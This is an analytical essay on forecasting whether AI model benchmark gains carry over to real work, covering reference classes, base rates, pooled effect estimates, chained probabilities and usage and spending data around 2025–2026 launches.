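The most careful reviews describe a range of results instead of giving a single verdict. Mollick had early access to Fable 5.2 and describes several projects in One Useful Thing. He asked the model for an original entrepreneurship study and spent less than an hour on it. The paper had a clever design and, on a first read, was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. It was also 182 pages long and not publishable, and no human had fully checked the results. The model also wrote a business plan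 that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business. Reviews like this can help readers identify faults to look for, but they don't measure how often those faults occur.

Reviews are best at identifying the kinds of work on which a model is better or worse, especially when the reviewer did the same job with both models and reports which one they kept using. They are much weaker evidence of the size of a gain, and almost useless for judging whether people finish more work. They can even mislead about which model is better. Reviewers praised GPT-5's coding, but the maintainers in METR's blind review later rated its code below Opus 4's.

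### Choosing the class

A useful case should resemble the launch in question in at least four ways.

- **Developer.** Models from one company tend to share strengths, and the company tends to choose the same sort of tests for its tables.
- **Size of the gain.** Fable 5.1 gained two points on the Remote Labor Index and Fable 5.2 gained 23, so the smaller release says little about what follows a gain like the larger one.
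- **Kind of task.** Opus 4.5 changed how some programmers worked but passed only about four more freelance projects than Sonnet 4.5.
- **Harness.** Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 ran in different harnesses on the Remote Labor Index, so the step between them is a poor guide to a release that changes only the model.

Each requirement for a match removes cases. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether OpenAI's next flagship will hold up on work-like tests. Requiring the same developer leaves three launches, but whether GPT-5 held up on such tests is unknown, so only two are usable. If the announced gain is as modest as GPT-6.2 Astra's, GPT-6 Astra no longer matches and one case remains. If OpenAI also updates its Codex harness for the new model, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, there may be no matching case left.

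The table shows how the base rate for a verdict of "held" on work-like tests changes with the class. It leaves out unknown verdicts.

| Reference class | Held | Known cases | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six launches, against the developer's earlier model | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Launches in 2026 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Anthropic's launches | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| OpenAI's launches | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| All six, counting a lead of 40 Elo points as clear | 3 | 5 | 60% |
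| All six, against the best model a buyer already had | 0 | 5 | 0% |

The last row differs most because developers usually improve on their own earlier models but rarely beat every alternative on every test. In Journal du Net's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 10 points above Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench, but about the same on OSWorld and 100 Elo points lower on AA-Briefcase. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 was clearly ahead of Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index and AutomationBench, but not on OSWorld or AA-Briefcase, and it trailed on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. He expects most users to notice little difference between the two. The last row is therefore a better reference than the first for a company deciding whether to switch.

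A single launch raises the base rate from 40% to 60%. Fable 5's lead on GDPval was 42 Elo points, so lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 changes its verdict from "partly held" to "held". Five cases are too few for a precise estimate. With two successes in five, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 5% to 85%. With none in five, it runs from 0% to 52%, so the last row doesn't mean that such a gain is impossible.

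A broader reference class gives a narrower interval, but its cases resemble the new launch less. Looser criteria for success also group different outcomes together. In all five known cases, test scores at least partly carried over to practical work, so a forecaster who counted partial carryover as success would start with a forecast near 100% and learn almost nothing about which buyers would benefit.

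### Benchmarks as cases

Earlier benchmarks can also serve as reference cases. A forecaster can check whether practical performance improved after scores on a benchmark rose, and give more weight to a new model's gains on benchmarks where it did.

| Benchmark | Gain | What followed | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low 70s to nearly 80% in November 2025 | Some programmers changed how they worked; no measured rise in output | Almost none, and many faulty tasks |
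| SWE-Bench Pro | 5 to 18 points in each of five upgrades | No rise in merge rates that were already near their ceiling | Little, with about 30% of tasks broken |
| GDPval | 39% for GPT-5 to 60% for Opus 4.5 | About five more projects of 240 on the Remote Labor Index | OpenAI now uses a successor |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 98% for GPT-6 Astra | New results on prime numbers, and praise from people with hard mathematics | None |
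| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra | Almost no change on a broad index; mixed reviews | Some |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% | Nobody has measured it | More than half |

Test scores in advanced mathematics have the best record of carrying over to practical work. The launch of GPT-6 Astra included a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. OpenAI chose that example, but independent users' accounts of GPT-6.2 Astra also suggest that the scores carry over. Mathematical research closely resembles its benchmarks, since both start from a precise statement and end with something a reader can check.

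Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, who built GDPval at OpenAI, found that scores were rising roughly linearly and that the best models were approaching expert performance. At about the same time, agents failed almost every project on the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* notes that GDPval's tasks are well defined and that the freelance market had changed little since generative AI arrived. Epoch AI expects progress on both tests to track real usefulness, but thinks their tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that a whole job is automated. A 20-point gain on GDPval in 2025 was therefore much less useful to a freelancer's client than it sounded.

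Gains on the Remote Labor Index should carry over better to practical work, because its projects are real commissions. But nobody can confirm this now, because the Online Labour Index no longer tracks freelance job postings.

A test becomes less able to detect improvement as scores approach the maximum. Suppose a new model doubles the odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. If the old model scored 50%, the new one scores 67%, and the 17-point gain is well outside the margin of error of about 10 points. If the old model scored 95%, the new one scores 97.4%, and the 2.4-point gain is within the margin of about 4 points, so the test can't reliably detect it.

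In OpenAI's September tables, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a range of about seven questions, but between 21.4% and 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Anthropic already considered GPQA saturated when it launched Fable 5, and FrontierMath Tier 4 is now similarly saturated. The published percentages fit a set of 41 problems, so GPT-6 Astra's ten-point lead over Fable 5.1 is four problems, and the next model can solve at most one more than Astra.

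New tasks can make a saturated test useful again. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI then built a version from flaws found between June and August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The new version may contain harder flaws, or the old flaws may have been in the models' training data. Either way, a forecaster should start a separate record for the new version, because the practical results that followed gains on the old test are weak evidence of what will follow gains on the new one.

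Saturation also distorts the record of past launches, because developers tend to drop saturated tests from their launch tables. The reported gains then come from tests with room to improve, and they can stay large at each launch even if practical gains are shrinking.

### Missing and forgotten cases

The six launches are on the list because people talked about them. Quieter releases get fewer reviews and less testing, and their gains are probably smaller. The Remote Labor Index allows a rough check, because its graders have also scored six models outside the list (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). Those models beat their developers' best earlier scores by 0.4 to 4.2 points. Of the five listed launches with scores, three (Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2) did so by at least 5 points.

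| Releases with scores on the Remote Labor Index | Rose at least 5 points | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Launches on the list | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Other releases | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| All | 3 of 11 | 27% |

A forecaster who remembered only the famous launches would start with an estimate more than twice as high as one who listed every release. The five-point threshold exaggerates this difference somewhat, because five points are harder to gain from a low score. On the bell-curve scale used earlier for this index, the step from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 was about 0.35 standard deviations, almost as large as the next step, to Fable 5. However, an unknown part of the step to Opus 4.8 came from the new harness.

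Even the longer list omits some models. The Center for AI Safety plans to keep adding the results of major releases, and human grading is expensive, so a minor or disappointing model may never get a score. A developer may also abandon a model before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and such a model never becomes a case.

Leaving out launches with unknown verdicts assumes they would have turned out like the known ones, and counting them as failures assumes the worst. It is safer to calculate the base rate twice, counting the unknowns once as failures and once as successes. On work-like tests, scores held for two of the six launches and one is unknown, so the share that held is between 33% and 50%. At the acceptance step, scores partly held for three and three are unknown, so the share that at least partly held is between 50% and 100%. For output, all six are unknown, so the share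 could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

GPT-5's acceptance verdict will probably never be known, because nobody has a reason to run a trial of a model that old. GPT-6.2 Astra is less than three weeks old, so someone may still test it. A forecaster who wants better base rates next year could list every release from each developer as it appears, write down the evidence each verdict will need, and ask a second person to code the cases without seeing the first person's verdicts.

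## Setting the probability

Suppose a developer announces a coding model that scores 10 points above its predecessor on SWE-Bench Pro, and a software company wants to know the probability that programmers who switch to it will get more done. Most of the figures in this example come from Hua's study of Claude upgrades.

The company needs a threshold for "more done". One option is a rise of more than 1 percentage point in the merge rate. Hua's developers started at 94.5%, so a 1-point rise would cut their share of unmerged changes by almost a fifth. Another option, closer to what an employer wants, is at least 5% more merged changes a week. The calculation starts with the merge rate because it has the best records.

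### Starting from counts

Anthropic published SWE-Bench Pro scores for both the old and the new model in six of the upgrades that Hua studied. None of the six raised the merge rate by more than chance could explain, so the raw base rate is 0 out of 6. A forecast of 0% would still be too low, because six failures can't prove that a seventh upgrade will fail.

Laplace's rule of succession avoids an estimate of zero. If an event happened *S* times in *n* cases, the rule gives (*S* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the probability that it will happen next time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes this as adding one virtual success and one virtual failure to the record. For the six upgrades, the rule gives 1/8, or 12.5%. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, adds only half a success and half a failure, which gives 0.5/7, or about 7%.

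The two answers differ because they start from different beliefs about the success rate. *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains that the rule treats every possible rate as equally plausible before any data arrive. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, so its estimate falls faster after a run of failures. Six cases are too few for either answer to be exact. By the rule of three, explained in John D. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event*, the underlying rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n* after *n* failures and no successes. With six failures that is 50%, but the rule is rough for such small numbers, and an exact calculation gives 39%.

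Both formulas also assume that the six upgrades are independent, and they are not. All six involve one company's models and one coding tool, so anything peculiar to that tool or its users affected every comparison. Hua counts a developer once for every upgrade they made, so the same person can appear in several comparisons. Two of the releases, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, came only six days apart.

Statisticians adjust for correlation between cases by reducing the number of cases. If the average correlation is *ρ*, then *n* cases count as about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. The table applies Laplace's rule to the reduced number.

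| Correlation between upgrades | Independent cases | Probability for the next launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |

Nobody has measured the correlation, but treating the six upgrades as about two cases is easier to defend than treating them as six. The new model might come from another company, and the programmers might use another tool or work in teams that review every change. Hua's data contain almost no evidence about such settings, however many Claude upgrades they include. With two cases, half of the weight in the estimate comes from the virtual success and failure, so the 25% mostly reflects a lack of evidence.

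This argument doesn't hold if the new model is also Anthropic's and a repeat of Hua's study will settle the question. The same tool and the same ceiling on the merge rate will then apply again, which makes the record more relevant, so a figure of 12.5% or lower is better.

Sevilla and Erdil use an earthquake example to show how much the choice of unit matters. If a region has had no earthquakes for ten years and a seismologist counts that as one quiet decade, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Counting it as ten quiet years gives 52%. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* warns that someone who makes too many arbitrary choices in defining a base rate can give in to their biases, so the forecaster should decide how many cases the upgrades count as before calculating anything.

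A worse weakness of counting is that an upgrade can raise the merge rate without the rise being statistically significant. Hua estimates that a study needs about 650 to 1,500 switching developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change, and the largest upgrade had 458. Based on the published intervals, the chance that none of the six upgrades would show a significant rise is about 43% if each truly raised the merge rate by 1 point, and about 86% if none had any effect. The count of zero therefore favours "no effect" over "1 point each" by only two to one. It does rule out a 3-point gain from every upgrade, since the chance of seeing no significant rises would then be below 0.1%.

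### Using the size of the effects

Averaging the estimated effects uses more of the information than counting verdicts does. Hua's two main estimates of a better model's effect on the merge rate are +1.4 points for having access to Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3) and −0.9 points for the average upgrade (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

A precise estimate should count for more than a vague one. The usual method weights each estimate by 1/*s*², where *s* is its standard error. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors here are 5.7/3.92 = 1.45 and 2.1/3.92 = 0.54, and the weights are 0.47 and 3.48. The average is

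(0.47 × 1.4 − 3.48 × 0.9)/(0.47 + 3.48) ≈ −0.6

with a standard error of 1/√(0.47 + 3.48), or about 0.5. This treats the two estimates as independent. They overlap a little, since both use developers' work from late May and June, so the true standard error is probably somewhat larger.

This average describes past launches, and the next one may differ from it. The forecaster therefore has to assume a spread, *τ*, which is the standard deviation of the true effect from one launch to another. The probability that the next gain exceeds *x* is then

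1 − Φ((*x* + 0.6)/√(0.5² + *τ*²))

With a spread of 1 point, the square root is about 1.12. The probability of a gain above 1 point is then about 7%, and the probability of any gain is about 29%. Both probabilities depend heavily on the spread.

| Assumed spread between launches, in points | Gain above 1 point | Any gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 19% |
| 1 | 7% | 29% |
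| 2 | 22% | 38% |
| 3 | 30% | 42% |

The first row is what a forecaster gets by assuming that every launch has the same effect. It is far too confident, yet it is what people implicitly assume when they apply a study's average directly to a new model. (The table keeps the average at −0.6. Strictly, a larger spread should give the individual upgrades more equal weights, which changes 7% to 8% in the third row and 22% to 19% in the fourth.)

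The spread of one point is a judgement, because Hua's data are consistent with a wide range of values. The five main upgrades differ from one another by no more than chance would produce, so the best estimate from them is zero. A standard calculation on all eight upgrades in Hua's appendix gives about 0.5 points, with an upper limit of nearly 4. Very large spreads are less plausible, because a merge rate that starts at 94.5% can't rise by more than 5.5 points.

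The average is also open to doubt. Taken literally, −0.6 means that better models make developers' work slightly less likely to survive, but merge rates also fell after most of the releases among developers who did not switch. The main estimate also weights every code change equally, so the heaviest users dominate it. When Hua weighted every developer equally and subtracted the change among those who did not switch, the effect of an upgrade was 0.0 points, with an interval from −2.5 to +2.5. With that average and a spread of 1 point, there is a 27% probability of a gain above 1 point and a 50% probability of any gain. The first average is more relevant to a company with a few heavy users, and the second to one that cares about its typical programmer. For the hypothetical launch, a reasonable estimate of the probability of a gain above 1 point is about 15%.

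The same problem affects METR's first trial, which found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. If we ignore differences between settings, the trial's confidence interval implies a nearly 99% chance that AI slows such developers down. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* adjusts this result using the spread between repeated trials in medicine and economics. The probability of an average slowdown then falls to between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumption, and a repeat trial could plausibly find anything from 55% less time to 193% more. The paper suggests that even this range may be too narrow, because AI's effects probably vary more than a drug's. Medical trials are a strange reference class for coding tools, but using their spread is better than assuming that results don't vary between settings.

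The choice of outcome can affect the probability as much as the spread does. Hua also found that developers who switched merged 2.4% more changes a week than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2% and a standard error of 3.9 points. If the effect varies between launches by another 3 points, which is again a judgement, the standard deviation for the next launch is √(3.9² + 3²), or 4.9 points. The probability of any gain in merged changes is then 69%, compared with 29% for a gain in the merge rate. The probability of at least 5% more merged changes is about 30%.

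The difference between counting verdicts and measuring effects also appears outside software, in a biology trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted the steps of building a virus, half with AI models and the internet and half with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the core sequence, and no individual task showed a significant difference. A forecaster who counted verdicts would have recorded only failures, but the group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI would raise the success rate on a new task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

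A rough calculation from that range gives only about a 13% probability of a doubled success rate. Both "AI probably helps a little" and "AI probably doesn't help much" are fair readings of the trial, so the forecast has to specify the size of the gain. The researchers chose their pooled model after seeing the results, and they compared AI with no AI rather than a new model with an old one. The trial is therefore useful for its method, but not as a source for the company's number.

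### Chaining the four steps

The company can also build its forecast from the four steps: reproduction, work-like tests, acceptance and output. For each step, the forecaster estimates the probability of a gain twice, once assuming the previous step showed one and once assuming it did not. At the last step, a gain means at least 5% more merged changes a week.

| Step | If the previous step showed a gain | If it did not |
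|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 90% (no previous step) | – |
| Work-like tests | 70% | 20% |
| Acceptance | 70% | 25% |
| Output | 40% | 10% |

These probabilities are judgements, and some have better evidence than others. A 10-point gain on 731 tasks is too large to be chance, and none of the six reference launches failed at reproduction. Five of those launches had enough results on work-like tests, and in each of the five at least one such test showed a clear gain. The 40% for output is the least certain, because hardly anyone has measured output after an upgrade.

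The calculation adds up both ways of reaching each step:

- Work-like tests: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65
- Acceptance: 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.54
- Output: 0.54 × 0.4 + 0.46 × 0.1 = 0.26

The forecast for output is 26%, close to the 30% from Hua's weekly counts. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two figures aren't independent, because anyone who has read Hua's study will have it in mind when choosing the 40%.

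The chance of a gain at all four steps is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 18%, where each number after the first is the chance of a gain at that step given gains at the earlier ones. A common mistake is to multiply the overall probabilities of the steps instead, 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.54 × 0.26, which gives 8%. That would be correct if the steps were independent, but a model that does well at one step tends to do well at the next, since the same underlying ability helps with both.

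The answer to the company's question is higher than 18%, because output can rise even if some earlier steps show no gain. Such cases account for nearly 9 of the 26 percentage points. A work-like test may have been too easy to show an improvement. Reviewers might accept the same share of work from both models, but programmers might finish it faster with the new one. The developer may have improved the coding tool at the same time as the model. A faster or cheaper model could also let people attempt jobs they used to skip, which no comparison on a fixed set of tasks would reveal.

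The reverse happened in the biology trial. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked stages, but about as few of its members finished the core sequence as in the group without AI. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. A lead at the early stages does little to raise the completion rate if a later stage stops nearly everyone.

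The table also helps a forecaster decide what to research. Raising the probability of reproduction from 90% to 100% moves the final forecast only from 26% to 27%, while changing the 40% at the last step to 20% or 60% moves it to 15% or 37%. Asking programmers how often the old model fails them will therefore improve the forecast more than spending the same time checking the benchmark.

The same structure works outside software, although there are no upgrade studies there to count or average. A design agency has more room to gain than Hua's programmers, so it might put its last step at 60%, which gives a forecast of 37%. The agency has no data to check that forecast, so anything from 20% to 55% would be reasonable.

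### Adjusting for the features of a launch

So far the forecast uses only the size of the announced gain. Other features of the launch should change it too, and a likelihood ratio measures how much. The ratio is the probability of seeing a feature if the gain will carry over to practical work, divided by the probability of seeing it if the gain will not. The forecaster converts the forecast probability to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

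Suppose the new model can finish some hard tasks that its predecessor never managed. The forecaster thinks this would be true of 60% of launches that raise output by at least 5%, and of 40% of launches that don't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The starting probability of 26% gives odds of 0.26/0.74 = 0.35. Multiplying by 1.5 gives new odds of 0.53, and a new probability of 0.53/1.53, or about 35%. The ratio is modest because new models usually improve on hard tasks, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests found, whether or not output rises by 5%. A team with a backlog of such tasks could justify a higher ratio.

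The forecast needs almost no adjustment if independent runs confirm the gain, because the forecaster already expected that result, and only an unexpected result can move a forecast much. In the chain, confirmation moves the forecast by about 1 point, but if the runs don't find the gain, it drops from 26% to 20%.

In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how hypothetical test results would change their views. Scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine learning tasks, would hardly have changed them, since many already expected models to max out that benchmark by 2027. Evidence that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects would have changed their views. A model launch resembles the first case if it reports another rise on a familiar benchmark, and may resemble the second if it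 reports a new ability.

A new ability, such as working unattended for a day or operating ordinary desktop software, could justify a ratio of 2 or more for people whose work needs it. For everyone else the ratio is 1, which means no change. A lower price matters mainly to teams that limit their use of the model, and the relevant figure for them is the cost per task, not the price per token. A real fall in that cost might justify a ratio of about 1.2 for a question about output and a much higher one for a question about spending.

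Multiplying several ratios is valid only if each feature is separate evidence. A forecaster might assign 1.2 for lower cost, 1.5 for hard tasks and 1.5 for a new ability, which together raise the forecast from 26% to 49%. But if the tasks are hard because they take a day of unattended work, and the new ability is working unattended for that long, the last two ratios count the same fact twice. Counting it once gives 39%. Double counting is easy because launch announcements describe one improvement in many ways.

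### How well people have forecast such effects

METR's first trial is the closest test of this kind of forecasting, and the forecasts were poor. Before each task, Becker and colleagues asked the participating developers how long it would take with and without AI. They also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the trial's result.

| Forecasters | Predicted change in time with AI |
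|---|---|
| Developers in the trial | −24% |
| Economics experts | −39% |
| Machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The experts had detailed information about the study design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and METR offered them money for accuracy. They still expected tasks to take about 0.6 times as long with AI, but the tasks took 1.19 times as long, so the forecasts were off by a factor of nearly two. Even after the trial, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

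The developers were better at judging differences between tasks. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. The slowdown from AI shrank steadily as the time they expected it to save grew, and there was no slowdown on the tasks where they expected AI to help most. The company can therefore ask its programmers which jobs a new model will help with, and use measurements to estimate the size of the gain.

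Forecasts of experiments in general are often too optimistic. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 social science projects, 66 of which had reported results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, although the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident people were less accurate.

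Forecasters can remain too optimistic even after seeing evidence of failure. Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which researchers and policy practitioners forecast the result of a field trial. Some of them learned that a pilot had found no effect, but this didn't change their forecasts, which were too high. Self-declared experts were the most resistant to this evidence. Someone who reads Hua's results and then forecasts a 20% rise in output because the new model feels impressive is making the same error.

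An easy remedy is to average several people's forecasts. *Predicting Experimental Results* collected academics' forecasts for an online experiment with nearly 10,000 participants, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, though, and all three groups in METR's trial were wrong in the same direction.

Forecasters have predicted AI models' test scores better than the consequences of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 13 points too low for OSWorld. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the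 actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Because the errors on consequences went in both directions, cutting every forecast by a fixed amount would not have corrected them. Epoch suggests that forecasters did worse on consequences partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

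AI models now forecast some kinds of effect well. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to predict the results. The papers had all appeared after the models' training data ended. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, tested on the 21 most recent papers, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Its average squared error was about half that of always predicting no effect.

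Vivalt also asked the models for 80% intervals, which should contain the true result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the intervals contained it 74.7% to 82.9% of the time, a difference from 80% that chance could explain. For the oldest model, GPT-5.1, the figure was only 65.3%. Errors tended to be larger where the intervals were wider, so an interval's width gave some indication of how hard the result was to predict.

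This record may not extend to AI launches. Most of the studies were randomised trials with detailed plans, and Vivalt notes that such studies may be the easiest to forecast. A few papers produced most of the squared error, so a model that is usually close can still be badly wrong about a particular study. The accuracy would also be too low to forecast a small change in the merge rate. At a merge rate of 94.5%, one standard deviation is about 23 points, so an error of 0.053 standard deviations is 1.2 points, which is larger than the 1-point gain in the company's first question.

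### The width of the interval

These records suggest that people's unaided estimates of productivity gains tend to be too high, so the forecaster should move them towards zero. Hua's +2.4% is a measurement and needs no such correction, but the range around it is probably too narrow because it depends on a guessed spread.

GPT-5.1's record gives a rough idea of how much to widen the interval. If errors follow a bell curve, 80% intervals that contain only 65% of results need to be about 1.4 times as wide. Nobody has a track record of forecasting how AI upgrades affect output, so it is prudent to assume similar overconfidence.

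For weekly merged changes, the original 80% interval runs from about −4% to +9%. Multiplying its width by 1.4 gives about −6% to +11%. The probability of at least 5% more merged changes rises from 30% to 35%, and the probability of any gain falls from 69% to 64%. Widening the interval moves every probability towards 50%, so it can make a forecast less cautious about a gain. For example, it would raise a 7% probability of a large improvement.

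If the new model really finishes some hard tasks its predecessor could not, both methods now give a 35% chance of at least 5% more merged changes. The chain's figure is more doubtful because it is largely one person's judgement, and people tend to overestimate such gains. The company could reasonably settle on 30%, with the interval of −6% to +11%, and about a 15% chance that the merge rate rises by more than 1 point. For a manager who would switch models only for a 10% gain, the same distribution gives about a 13% chance of one.

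## Updating after release and settling the forecast

On launch day, the software company estimated a 30% probability that its programmers would merge at least 5% more changes a week with the new model. Evidence will arrive for months, and most of the early evidence is weak. The last two columns below show what the 30% should become after each kind of evidence, depending on whether it favours the new model.

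| Evidence | Arrives after | Main confounder | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent index scores | Days | Harness and effort differ from the buyer's | 31% | 23% |
| Early reviews | Days | Reviewers know which model they are using | 32% | 28% |
| Preference votes | 1–2 weeks | Style | 32% | 28% |
| Usage and spending shares | 2–8 weeks | Price | 34% | 26% |
| The buyer's own blind test | 3–4 weeks | Test tasks differ from daily work | 52% | 15% |
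| Repository data | 5 weeks or more | Who chose the new model, and for what | 39% | 23% |
| Randomised trial | 6 months or more | Missing people and tasks | 72% | 8% |

The first row follows from the earlier chain of four steps, in which reproduction was likely anyway. The other rows are judgements, including the assumption that a favourable result on the buyer's own test multiplies the odds by 2.5 and an unfavourable one by 0.4. A forecaster shouldn't apply every row in full, because the sources overlap. Reviewers read the index scores before they write, and buyers read the reviews.

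Preference votes deserve little weight for this question because voters judge an answer moments after reading it, before they can know whether any code in it will still work a week later.

### What usage and spending show

People choose models partly for their price, so usage can rise without any gain in quality. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account, ranks models by the tokens they process, and it warns that these rankings "measure adoption, not quality". In its *AI Model Rankings* (2026), which runs to 9 September, most of the top ten models are cheap or free. None is from Anthropic, and the only one from OpenAI is the inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna.

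The investor Tunguz (2026) matched OpenRouter's most used models to their scores on Artificial Analysis's index. From November 2025 to May 2026, about 84% of the tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below the best one on the list. Tunguz notes that the data exclude use through the developers' own services.

A discount last summer came close to an experiment on how price affects use. OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6 on the same day in July, then cut the prices of two, Terra and Luna, for 19 days. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold. Use of the third version, Sol, rose 1.1-fold at its old price, then jumped when Sol was discounted too. Luna's growth would therefore have been a misleading measure of its quality.

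Spending is a better signal than tokens because buyers who pay more for a model presumably expect more from it. Walker's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (2026) puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, at about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens but 26% of its spending. The two measures can rank the same model very differently. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 eighth by tokens on OpenRouter in the second week of October. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) reports that the same model took the largest share of October's spending, just over 14%, on Vercel's AI Gateway, a similar service.

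Spending also depends on price. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that Fable 5's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August. Anthropic had released Opus 5 in late July at about half the price, and more of Fable 5's users moved to it than to any other model. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 came close to Fable 5, and Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) concludes that Fable's extra sophistication wasn't decisive for most customers. Fable 5's gain on tests could still be real, since the fall in spending only shows that most of these teams didn't think the difference was worth double the price.

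Comparing models at the same price removes much of this problem. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart in September at the same price per token. In its first 12 days, Astra accounted for 7.7% of the gateway's spending, against 3.7% for Fable 5.1, and twice as many teams used it. Astra cost twice as much per token as Sol, yet within two days it accounted for about a third of spending on OpenAI's models. Users' willingness to pay more is better evidence than growth during a discount. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that overall demand responded little to price and that users often put quality ahead of cost.

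Some of the early spending on Astra probably came from people trying it out. TechRadar reports that a typical model on Vercel's gateway reaches its peak within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. If a model keeps its share in the second month, when a cheaper alternative is available, that is stronger evidence that it is useful in practice than heavy use in its first two weeks.

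These data are of little use for judging work outside software. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payments by American business customers of Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. A law firm that follows spending shares is therefore mostly tracking what technology companies prefer.

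### Repository data and trials

After a month or so, researchers can count how often developers keep the code they wrote with each model. These counts can mislead because different people choose different models. Hua compared changes made with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on seven Wednesdays in July and August. Projects merged Opus 4.8's changes 2.6 percentage points more often, a statistically significant lead for the model with the lower benchmark score. Among developers who used both models, the lead was 2.1 points, and within the same developer and project it was 0.9 points, which chance could explain. Data from a single day are even less reliable. Fable 5 led by 2.9 points on 10 June and trailed by 4.2 on 8 July.

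Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when people choose which model to use, but they are slow, and people don't always use what the researchers assign them. METR took six months to report on its second trial, and missing participants and tasks had made the results unreliable. Hua cites a company field experiment in which only 44% of the developers who received an AI coding tool had adopted it after 29 weeks. If the tool raised its users' output by 10%, the average for everyone who received it would rise by 4.4%. Detecting a 4.4% effect would take about five times as many people as detecting a 10% effect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

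### How many cases a study needs

For two equal groups, a rough formula for the number of cases per group is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the starting rate and *d* is the gain. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size.

| Starting rate | Gain to detect | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
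| 94.5% | 1 point | 8,150 |
| 94.5% | 2 points | 2,040 |
| 60% | 5 points | 1,510 |
| 60% | 10 points | 380 |

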